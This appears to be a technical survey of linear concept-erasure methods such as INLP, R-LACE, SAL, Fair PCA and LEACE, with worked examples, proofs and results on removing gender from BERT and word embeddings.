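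The classifier gave height no weight because height adds nothing once the horizontal coordinate is known. When that coordinate is removed, height becomes informative. An eraser therefore has to remove all the evidence of the concept, including evidence that a good classifier doesn't need.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues give a geometric version of the same argument. When a boundary separates two groups, a support vector machine sets the boundary's direction using only points on the groups' outer edges, whereas the mean depends on every point. In their experiments on word vectors, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 INLP rounds. For a concept with K classes, Mean Projection removes K − 1 directions.

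Its weakness is that a few outliers can pull a mean far from most of the points. The groups can then have equal means and still be easy to separate with a threshold, as in the earlier example where 1% of the women had the value 99. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose projecting along the line between the groups' Tukey medians. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of data points that can lie on one side of a flat boundary through it, counting any on the boundary. A Tukey median is a point with the greatest depth.

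Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that after this projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two medians' depths. A Tukey median of n points in d dimensions has a depth of at least n/(d + 1), so for two groups of 7,500 words each in 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 mistakes among 15,000 words. The bound is close to the best possible, since for some datasets no single projection can force many more. They tested only the version with means, which they recommend, because Tukey medians take so long to compute in high dimensions.

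### R-LACE

INLP removes the direction that is best for predicting the concept, which need not be the best one to remove. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues optimise the removal directly, as a minimax game. A projection P that may flatten k directions competes with a linear predictor with weights θ:

max over P of min over θ of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

Here ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy, and zₙ is the concept label of the vector xₙ. The predictor is trained to minimize the total loss, and the projection is chosen to maximize it. Ravfogel and colleagues write the minimum on the outside, but they evaluate candidate projections in the order shown here, by training a classifier on the projected vectors.

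Ravfogel and colleagues solve the game exactly for squared error with centred data. The direction to remove is Σₙ zₙxₙ, the covariance between the representation and the concept. The best remaining predictor then gives everyone the average label, so its mean squared error equals the variance of the labels. A regression version of INLP would first remove a different direction, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, where X is the matrix with one vector per row and z is the list of labels. In the six-point example, the first formula gives (6, 12), which is parallel to the mean difference, and the second gives (1, 0). Ravfogel and colleagues use this discrepancy to prove that INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions.

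For classification they found no such formula, so they search numerically. One obstacle is that the projections do not form a convex set, so a mixture of two projections need not be a projection. In two dimensions, for example, the average of the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes halves every vector. Applying it twice quarters them, whereas applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once. A gradient step from a projection also usually produces a matrix that is not a projection.

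R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, called the Fantope. The eraser is P = I − A, where A is the part it removes. Each eigenvalue of A is the fraction of a vector's component along the corresponding eigenvector that A removes. If A is a projection onto k directions, k of its eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. The Fantope is the smallest convex set containing all such projections. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k, so it allows partial removal.

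R-LACE then repeats three steps:

1. Hold A fixed and take a gradient step on θ to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on A to raise the loss.
3. Make A symmetric and move it to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

In the third step, the algorithm subtracts the same number γ from every eigenvalue, sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, and adjusts γ until the new eigenvalues add up to k. For example, if k = 1 and a gradient step has left eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1, then γ = 0.35 gives new eigenvalues of 0.95, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 1.

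At the end, R-LACE rounds A to a true projection by raising the k largest eigenvalues to 1 and lowering the others to 0. Without rounding, an eigenvalue of 0.95 would only shrink its direction to a twentieth of its size, and a probe could undo this with a weight 20 times as large. But rounding also fully restores any partly removed direction whose eigenvalue isn't among the k largest. If two eigenvalues were 0.5 with k = 1, the final projection would keep one of those directions in full, and the concept might be readable from it. In a run on word vectors with k = 6, Ravfogel and colleagues found six eigenvalues close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the rounding changed little.

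For fixed predictor weights, the loss is convex in A, so maximizing it over the Fantope can end at a local maximum. The relaxed game may therefore be less well behaved than the convex–concave problem that "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" describes. However, a convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the true projections. Against any fixed predictor, partial removal therefore cannot beat the best true projection, which may explain why the eigenvalues ended up so close to 0 and 1.

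Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that alternating steps may not reach an equilibrium, and the loss did not settle smoothly in their experiments. On word vectors, they ran 50,000 alternations. After every 1,000 batches, they froze the projection, trained the classifier until it stopped improving, and recorded its loss. They kept the projection with the highest loss, so the evidence for R-LACE's protection for classification is this test rather than a proof.

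The search worked well in practice. Removing the single direction it found from BERT's biography vectors reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to 52.48%. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier concluded from INLP that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but R-LACE showed that removing one can be enough. The equal-means theorem explains both findings. Many directions can help predict gender, as both coordinates did in the six-point example, but removing the mean difference is always enough for a binary concept. It is also the only single direction whose orthogonal removal makes the means equal. A perfect run of R-LACE with k = 1 would therefore take thousands of steps to find the direction that Mean Projection gets by subtracting two averages.

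Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small grayscale photographs of faces. The projection hid whether a person wore glasses by adding something like sunglasses to every face, and hid smiles by blurring the area around the mouth. For all six attributes they tried, removing one direction kept a linear classifier's accuracy within one percentage point of always guessing the majority class.

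### Spectral Attribute Removal

SAL extends the covariance approach to concepts with many classes or several labels. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, first compute the cross-covariance matrix, which for centred data is

Ω = (1/n) Σₙ xₙzₙᵀ.

SAL then applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as Ω = UΣVᵀ. The first column of U is a direction in the representation, and the first column of V is the combination of labels with which it has the greatest covariance. Each later pair of columns has the greatest covariance among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ are these covariances. SAL removes the directions in the first k columns of U from every vector and keeps the rest, whereas methods of this kind usually keep the leading directions.

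To choose k, Shao and colleagues set a threshold α and take the smallest k for which the first singular value is more than α times the (k + 1)th. If the singular values are 10, 4, 0.5 and 0 and α is 8, SAL removes two directions. The third direction, with a covariance of 0.5, stays in the vectors, so they are not linearly guarded. *LEACE* proves that guardedness requires removing every direction with a non-zero singular value. For K classes and centred data, there are at most K − 1 such directions. For a binary concept there is at most one, and SAL and Mean Projection are the same method.

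Removing one direction should be enough for two classes, but when Shao and colleagues removed one from word vectors, a linear classifier could still predict gender perfectly. Accuracy fell to 50.2% only after they removed a second. This is probably because the data were not centred. Without centring, the two columns of Ω are the class means, each multiplied by the share of words in its class. The leading direction can then reflect what the two means have in common, in which case the difference between them remains until the second direction is also removed.

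SAL is fast because it trains no classifiers. On one 2.2 GHz processor, SAL computed the projection for BERT's biography vectors in 0.35 seconds, while INLP took 35 minutes. For a set of tweets, SAL took 0.37 seconds and INLP took 100 minutes.

### Fair PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises vectors with fewer numbers by projecting them onto the subspace that stays closest to the original data. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) look for the best such summary from which a protected attribute cannot be recovered.

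Ideally, the summary would be statistically independent of the attribute. But for some datasets no linear projection of the chosen size achieves this, so they relax the goal in two ways. They consider only linear functions of the summary, and they require these to have zero covariance with the attribute, which is weaker than independence. If the columns of U span the subspace, the columns of X are the data and z lists the centred labels, the problem becomes

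maximise trace(UᵀXXᵀU), subject to UᵀU = I and zᵀXᵀU = 0.

The second condition makes the group means equal. The solution takes three steps:

1. Compute Xz, which is parallel to the difference between the group means.
2. Construct a set of d − 1 perpendicular axes, all at right angles to Xz.
3. Run ordinary PCA on the data as described by these axes, and keep as many components as desired.

Fair PCA removes exactly what Mean Projection removes if the user keeps all d − 1 components, and also discards the directions in which the data vary least if the user keeps fewer. Its running time for n vectors grows as nd² + d³, as in ordinary PCA, whereas earlier versions of fair PCA needed much slower optimisation methods.

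Kleindessner and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for the case where each group follows a Gaussian distribution and the two distributions have the same covariance matrix. The distributions can then differ only in their means, so making the means equal makes the distributions identical, and not even a nonlinear attacker can tell the groups apart. The proof assumes unlimited data, and real representations may not meet these conditions.

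To erase several attributes at once, such as gender and race, the method places their labels side by side in one matrix and removes every resulting direction. To aim for equal true positive rates on a particular task, Kleindessner and colleagues fit the projection only to people whose true outcome is positive.

### Partial removal and shared directions

Two of these methods can be adjusted to erase less. Shao and colleagues mix the SAL projection with the unedited vector, for cases where nobody can retrain the downstream classifier. Kleindessner and colleagues append a scaled-down copy of the ordinary PCA summary to the fair one. A downstream model whose training penalises large weights will make little use of the scaled-down information, but an attacker can scale it back up, as Shao and colleagues warn. These settings can reduce bias when nobody is trying to recover the protected attribute,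 but they do not protect privacy.

Fully removing a concept also removes any main-task information that lies along the same directions. To reduce this damage, Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first transform the representation so that concept and task overlap less, then apply an existing eraser. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average, at a similar level of leakage.

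In the table, K is the number of classes and d is the number of dimensions. All the guarantees apply to the data used to fit the eraser.

| Method | Inputs besides vectors and labels | Dimensions removed | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Type of classifier, number of rounds | One per round for a binary concept, up to K per round otherwise | Linear guardedness only once the removed directions contain all differences between class means | One trained classifier per round |
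| R-LACE | Loss, k, training settings | k (one was enough for gender) | None for classification, so a new probe must check the result | Thousands of gradient steps, each with an eigenvalue calculation |
| SAL | k or a threshold | k | Linear guardedness if k covers every non-zero singular value | One pass through the data and one decomposition |
| Mean Projection | None | K − 1 | Linear guardedness | One pass through the data |
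| Fair PCA | Number of dimensions to keep | At least K − 1 | Linear guardedness, and full independence for Gaussian groups with equal covariance | Same as ordinary PCA |

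## LEACE and the proof that its edit is the smallest

Many edits make the class means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that moves the vectors as little as possible on average.

### Which edits guard a concept

*LEACE* considers affine maps, r(x) = Px + b, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. The constant has no effect on covariances, so the covariance between the edited vectors and the concept is

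Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ,

where Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance matrix of the original vectors. By the equal-means theorem, the edited vectors are linearly guarded exactly when this product is zero. For a binary concept, P has to flatten the direction of the difference between the class means. The condition does not restrict what P does with everything else.

SAL, Mean Projection and Fair PCA all meet this condition if they remove enough directions. Belrose and colleagues could therefore prove that these methods guard a concept, which the methods' inventors had not done. To choose among the maps that meet the condition, Belrose and colleagues minimise the mean squared distance between the edited and original vectors, E‖r(X) − X‖², in the hope that vectors that barely move will keep most of their other information. The best constant is b = E[X] − P E[X], which leaves the overall mean unchanged.

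### Two ways to flatten the same direction

Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, with mean representations (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Over the whole population, x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 2. If Z is 1 for women and 0 for men, the cross-covariance is (0.25, 0).

An affine eraser replaces each coordinate with some combination a·x₁ + b·x₂, plus a constant that is zero here because the overall mean is zero. The covariance of this combination with gender is 0.25a, so a must be zero and both new coordinates can depend only on x₂. The best replacement for x₂ is x₂ itself. The best replacement for x₁ is the multiple of x₂ that predicts it most closely, and the least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance of x₂, or 2/2 = 1. LEACE therefore sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Its mean squared change is

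E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 4 − 2 × 2 + 2 = 2.

The orthogonal projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), for a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 4. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with its linear prediction from x₂, which has no covariance with gender because x₂ has none.

Both edits move points horizontally, the orthogonal projection to the vertical axis and LEACE to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. The point (3, 1) moves three units to (0, 1) under the orthogonal projection but only two units to (1, 1) under LEACE. LEACE moves points less on average, but not in every case. For example, the orthogonal projection leaves (0, 3) in place, while LEACE moves it three units to (3, 3).

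Guardedness fixes the direction in which an eraser moves each point, but not the line or subspace where the points land. LEACE chooses one that follows the correlations in the data. It is usually not perpendicular to the direction of movement, so the projection is oblique. Earlier researchers had assumed that an eraser should be an orthogonal projection, because that finds the nearest point when the line or subspace is already given.

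For a binary concept, the orthogonal and oblique projections are the same when the coordinate along the mean difference is uncorrelated with every coordinate perpendicular to it, because the perpendicular coordinates then can't be used to linearly predict the deleted one. This is always true of standardised data, in which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. *MidSteer* proves that on such data, deleting a concept's steering direction from a model's vectors is the same edit as LEACE.

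### Whiten, project, unwhiten

The general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[X]).

Here W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if there is one and otherwise ignores directions in which the data do not vary. The formula has three steps:

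1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by W, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1.
2. Project: find the part of the whitened vector that lies along the whitened cross-covariance.
3. Unwhiten: multiply that part by W⁺ to return it to the original scale, then subtract it from the original vector.

In the example, W is [[2, −1], [−1, 3]] divided by √10, and it maps the point (3, 1) to (1.58, 0). The whitened cross-covariance points along (2, −1), and the projection of (1.58, 0) onto that direction is (1.26, −0.63). Unwhitening turns this projection into (2, 0), and subtracting that from (3, 1) gives (1, 1), as before.

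### Why the same map is best under every norm

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but a model might be much more sensitive to some than to others. In the example, LEACE's edit is the smallest under any weighting of the directions, even if a change in x₂ counts 100 times as much as one in x₁, because LEACE leaves x₂ alone and gives x₁ its best possible replacement.

The general proof follows the same idea. Every norm that comes from an inner product measures a weighted sum of squared changes along some set of perpendicular axes. If P_i is the row of P that produces coordinate i along those axes, and the data are centred, the quantity to minimise is

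Σᵢ mᵢ E[(P_i·X − X_i)²], subject to Cov(P_i·X, Z) = 0 for every i,

where the weights mᵢ are never negative. Each row appears in only one term and has its own constraint, so each can be optimised separately. The weights then make no difference to the answer.

The remaining step is to replace each coordinate with the closest linear score that is uncorrelated with the concept. *LEACE* gives two proofs, one of which treats linear scores as vectors with covariance as their dot product. The scores uncorrelated with the concept form a subspace, and the closest one is found by orthogonal projection onto it. After whitening, the covariance of two scores equals the ordinary dot product of their weights, so the space of scores matches the space of representations. LEACE is therefore an orthogonal projection of scores rather than of representations. Choosing the closest uncorrelated score also does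 not depend on the choice of axes, so the same map is optimal for every such norm.

An oblique projection can lengthen vectors, which is a drawback in practice. For example, moving (0, 3) to (3, 3) increases its length from 3 to 4.24. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew until the output was no longer a valid number. SAL never caused this, since orthogonal projections cannot lengthen a centred vector. Belrose and colleagues now check whether the edit increases the total variance. If it does, they mix LEACE's matrix with SAL's until the variance matches the original. The mixture still guards the concept because both matrices send the cross-covariance to zero. In exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot increase the total variance of the data used to fit it, so rounding errors may have contributed to the growth.

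### Concepts measured on a scale

LEACE can also erase a continuous quantity such as age, because its derivation does not require the concept to be a category. The guarantee is then that no linear regression on the edited vectors achieves a lower squared error than always predicting the average age. It no longer extends to other convex losses, because zero covariance with age does not make the mean representation the same at every age.

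A concept with many dimensions can also force LEACE to remove too much. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) study what medical models learn from raw data beyond an expert's summary. In their toy example, a representation has four numbers, and the summary contains versions of the same four, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. If the whole summary is the concept, the cross-covariance covers all four dimensions and LEACE sends every vector to the same point. It discards the two weakly correlated numbers, even though the summary accounts for only 9% of the variance in each. Tello Ayala and colleagues instead remove only directions whose correlation with the summary reaches a chosen threshold, which keeps the two numbers but gives up linear guardedness.

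### Editing with the true label

LEACE needs labels when it is fitted but not when it edits new vectors. For a binary concept, its formula can be rewritten to show what it uses instead. Let c be the cross-covariance, p the share of inputs with Z = 1, and g(x) the least-squares prediction of the label from the vector. Then

r(x) = x − c (g(x) − p) / Var(g(X)).

In effect, LEACE predicts the label and moves the vector along the mean difference in proportion to the prediction. The mean squared change is ‖c‖² / Var(g(X)), so the edit can be smaller when the prediction is better. In the two-dimensional example, the prediction explains only an eighth of the variance in gender.

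Oracle LEACE uses the true label in place of the guess. EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, proved that this is the smallest possible edit that removes all covariance with the concept. For a binary concept, the formula becomes

x − (z − p)δ,

where δ is the difference between the class means. In the example, every woman's vector moves half a unit to the left and every man's half a unit to the right. The mean squared change is 0.25, an eighth of LEACE's.

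But moving each vector according to its label can make the vector reveal the label. Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men and 0 for everyone else. The best guess of gender from this number is right 60% of the time. The means differ by 0.2, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from each woman's value and adds 0.1 to each man's. Both means are now 0.5, but each woman's value is 0.9 or −0.1 and each man's is 1.1 or 0.1, so anyone can tell a person's gender from the value. Ordinary LEACE would replace every value with 0.5.

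EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can increase the information available to nonlinear models in this way. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on these vectors and expects Oracle LEACE to be most useful inside a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. LEACE cannot add information about the concept to a vector, because once fitted it edits the vector without using its label. Quirke and Belrose found in their image experiments that LEACE reliably made features harder to learn, while all of their quadratic erasers backfired.

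EleutherAI later derived Free Form LEACE, which covers the case between these two. It is the smallest edit among all functions of the vector, including nonlinear ones, and it does not need the label at editing time. It replaces the linear guess with the true probability of the concept given the vector, E[Z | X = x]. This probability is hard to estimate in high dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to estimate it, but the result then depends on how good the network is.

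| Edit | What it uses to move each vector | Mean squared change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | Position along the mean difference | 4 |
| LEACE | Best linear guess of the label | 2 |
| Free Form LEACE | True probability of the label given the vector | Between 0.25 and 2 |
| Oracle LEACE | True label | 0.25 |

LEACE and Oracle LEACE make the same edit when a linear function of the features predicts the label perfectly. In an example from *LEACE*, x₁ and the label are independent coin tosses with values of +1 and −1, and x₂ is their sum. The label equals x₂ − x₁, so both methods send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection.

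### Edit size and speed on BERT's vectors

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE by erasing gender from BERT's vectors for the *Bias in Bios* biographies. They tried removing 1 to 100 dimensions with INLP and R-LACE, while LEACE removed one. They then measured how accurately logistic regression could still predict gender and how far the vectors had moved. Only LEACE reduced the accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not.

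LEACE was also about 100 times as fast as R-LACE, because it computes covariances and decomposes matrices instead of training a projection against a classifier. It can update the covariances one batch at a time, without storing all the vectors. But this comparison leaves out SAL and Mean Projection, which are also fast and guard a binary concept exactly. LEACE's advantage over those two is that its edit is smaller.

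The erasure is perfect only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On the fitted data, a linear probe's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was always exactly 0.5. On new photographs, a linear attacker's AUROC averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. Some difference between the class means remains in new data. When the original signal is strong, the square of this difference, measured after whitening, grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples used to fit the eraser. Representations with more dimensions therefore need more labelled data for the same protection.

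### Least change and least harm

EleutherAI summarizes *LEACE* as inflicting "the least possible damage to the representation". The theorem proves that the edit is the smallest in squared distance among affine maps that erase the concept, but that edit may not do the least damage to a particular task.

The theorem also covers norms that put all their weight on a single direction, so no other affine map that guards the concept changes any given linear score less than LEACE does. Suppose a frozen linear layer already gives the best least-squares prediction of a task label. Its prediction error is uncorrelated with every linear score, so the guarded score closest to the original is also the most accurate one. Among affine maps that guard the concept, LEACE therefore raises the layer's squared error on the same data the least.

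If the layer is retrained, however, the size of the edit may not matter. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE produces (x₂, x₂) and the orthogonal projection produces (0, x₂). The second copy of x₂ adds no information, so a linear classifier can make the same predictions from either. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that the predictions are the same for any two projections that flatten the same directions, provided the classifier is trained to its unique optimum without a penalty on large weights. LEACE's smaller edit can help only when the later layers stay frozen or their training includes such a penalty.

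Holstege and colleagues also tested frozen layers by erasing gender stereotypes from the last layer of Meta's Llama language models while trying to keep factual gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. Before erasure, a one-unit increase in how factually male a profession is multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.71 in Llama 2 7B. That factor fell to 12.14 after LEACE and to 5.90 after SAL. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 3.50 with SAL. LEACE's smaller edit preserved more factual gender, but it doesn't depend on which information a task needs. An alternative called SPLINCE makes a larger edit to preserve the covariance with a chosen task label.

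Any linear eraser must do some harm. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers, placing features A and B in opposite directions on the same axis. Erasing B with LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting it from 0.853 to 0.502, but more than doubled the mean squared error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. No linear map can remove B here and keep A. If the two features lie on slightly different axes, an oblique map can separate them, but only by magnifying some vectors. Samanta and colleagues prove that the largest magnification is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This bound is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99.

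A similar overlap occurs in the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, where 88% of images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so the vectors still held most of the diagnostic information, but less of it was available to a linear detector. TC-LEACE, a variant that erases the tube information separately within each diagnosis, recovers most of the linear detector's loss.

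LEACE reduces task performance much less when the concept and the task have little to do with each other. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) fitted it to remove people's identities from vectors of face images, then applied the same projection to general image recognition. Apart from one model built to detect copied images, the image models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Their results with another linear projection were the same to within experimental noise.

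## Tests of debiased word embeddings

Much of the early evidence about linear erasers comes from word embeddings, which are lookup tables that give each word one fixed vector. An algorithm learns these vectors based on which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and differences between vectors capture relationships, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Most research now uses models such as BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, but fixed word vectors are still in use, according to *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026).

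### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. The arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". The researchers worried that applications using these vectors would reproduce such associations. For example, a search engine might rank John's page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

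To find a direction for gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference between the two word vectors in each of ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". The differences are not parallel, partly because words have several uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), so the researchers computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary most. The first component explained most of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction, g.

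The word vectors all have length 1, so the dot product w·g of a word vector w and the gender direction g is the cosine of the angle between them. A neutral word's association with this direction is called direct bias. Occupations' positions between "she" and "he" correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were.

### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main method, hard debiasing, treats words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", differently from other words. They picked 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

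The first step neutralises every other word by removing its part along the gender direction, w_g = (w·g)g, and rescaling the result to length 1:

w ← (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖.

The second step equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only in gender. If μ is the average of the two vectors and ν = μ − μ_g is the average without its gender part, each word in the pair becomes

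w ← ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first of which is gender, with "grandmother" at (0.6, 0.8), "grandfather" at (−0.28, 0.96), and "babysit" at (0.28, 0.96). The similarity of "babysit" is 0.94 to "grandmother" and 0.84 to "grandfather". Neutralising moves "babysit" to (0, 1), and equalising moves "grandmother" to (0.475, 0.88) and "grandfather" to (−0.475, 0.88). Both similarities are now 0.88. Any neutral word becomes equally similar to both words in any equalised pair, because the pair differs only along the gender direction, where the neutral word is zero. However, equalising also removes legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb for exempting something from a new rule.

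Hard debiasing did well on the tests that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also recognised indirect bias, in which gender-neutral words are close to each other because of gender. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the axis between those two words, though "bookkeeper" still was. The researchers acknowledged that they had no ground truth for measuring how much indirect bias remained.

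### Recovering the old associations

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured what remained. They tested the hard-debiased vectors and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to concentrate gender in its last coordinate, which users can then drop. They removed words that are gendered by definition, and labelled the others as male- or female-biased by their original position between "he" and "she". They then ran four kinds of test:

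- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, let the k-means algorithm sort them into two clusters without seeing the labels, and counted how many words fell on the side matching their old bias.
- **Classification.** From the 5,000 most biased words, they trained a nonlinear support vector machine on 1,000 and tested it on the other 4,000.
- **Neighbours.** They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased, and correlated this with the word's own original bias.
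- **Association.** They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017.

| Test | Google News vectors | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the matching cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
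| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

WEAT compares two sets of words, such as men's and women's names, by their similarity to two sets of attributes, such as career words (A) and family words (B). For each name w it computes

s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B,

and subtracts the total for one set of names from the total for the other. A permutation test then shuffles the names between the sets to see how often chance alone produces a larger difference. In the hard-debiased vectors, men's names were still significantly closer to career, mathematics and science words, and women's names to family and arts words, though the result for science was borderline (p = 0.047).

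### Why a zero projection is not enough

Most word vectors have only a small component along the gender direction g. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the absolute cosine between g and 327 occupation words averaged 0.08, and a vector with that cosine has less than 1% of its squared length along g. Neutralising changes little even for strongly gendered words. If "nurse" and "receptionist" both had a gender component of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.6, removing the component would lower the similarity only to (0.6 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.56. "Nurse" would no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it would still be close to "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

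Words far towards "he" also differ from words far towards "she" in other directions, as in the earlier six-point example. The most male-biased words on Gonen and Goldberg's list include "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-biased include "bra" and "breastfeeding". Setting every projection on g to zero leaves these two groups with different means, so the vectors are not linearly guarded. The clustering result confirms this, because k-means with two clusters divides the space with a flat boundary, which put 92.5% of the words on the correct side.

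*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that projection can make a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as "man" and "woman", meaning that the word has the same co-occurrence statistic with both. The proof assumes that the embedding reproduces these statistics perfectly and that some further conditions hold. The difference between a word's two statistics is then proportional to its dot product with "man" minus "woman", so removing that direction makes the word unbiased. With several pairs, the eraser must remove every direction that their differences span, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the first principal component. The guarantee does not cover other pairs, such as "policeman" and "policewoman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the clusters remain after debiasing.

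Removing more principal components does not solve the problem either. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed them one after another from three embeddings. The first removal almost eliminated direct bias, as expected, since that measure is based on the gender direction. With further removals, WEAT scores rose and fell irregularly, while the words moved steadily further from their original positions.

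### INLP on GloVe vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests with INLP, which uses labelled words to learn which directions to remove. They took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words and labelled 7,500 words each as male-biased, female-biased and neutral, based on their position between "he" and "she". Before debiasing, a linear classifier could tell the two gendered groups apart with 100% accuracy, which was guaranteed because the labels came from a single direction.

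After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3%. Removing learned directions was much more effective than removing hand-picked ones. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% after removing the differences between all ten of Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs. The comparison may somewhat favour INLP, because its classifiers separated three classes and a round could remove more than one direction. Still, removing even the full span of ten well-chosen pairs left much of the linear information in place.

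The clusters also disappeared. Their overlap with the gender labels fell from 100%, a perfect match, to 0.31%. This adds little to the first result, since two-way k-means can't separate equally large groups if no flat boundary can. The three WEAT associations were also no longer significant.

Nonlinear information about the labels remained in the vectors. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy, while the type of support vector machine that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors.

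The results of the neighbour test changed least. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of the remaining correlation may come from the words' meanings. If words for science and technology were originally male-biased, "chemist" will still have male-biased neighbours after erasure because it is near other scientific words. The test labels neighbours by their original bias, so "chemist" could pass only if its embedding moved away from words with related meanings.

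The same objection applies to part of Gonen and Goldberg's clustering result, since an algorithm that separates sports words from clothing words will largely reproduce the gender labels. But the remaining pattern can still be harmful, because a classifier can use a stereotyped topic as a stand-in for gender.

### One projection against 35 rounds

Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran the same tests with Mean Projection, which removes the difference between the two group means. One projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. With neutral words as a third class, two projections did about as well as 12 rounds of INLP.

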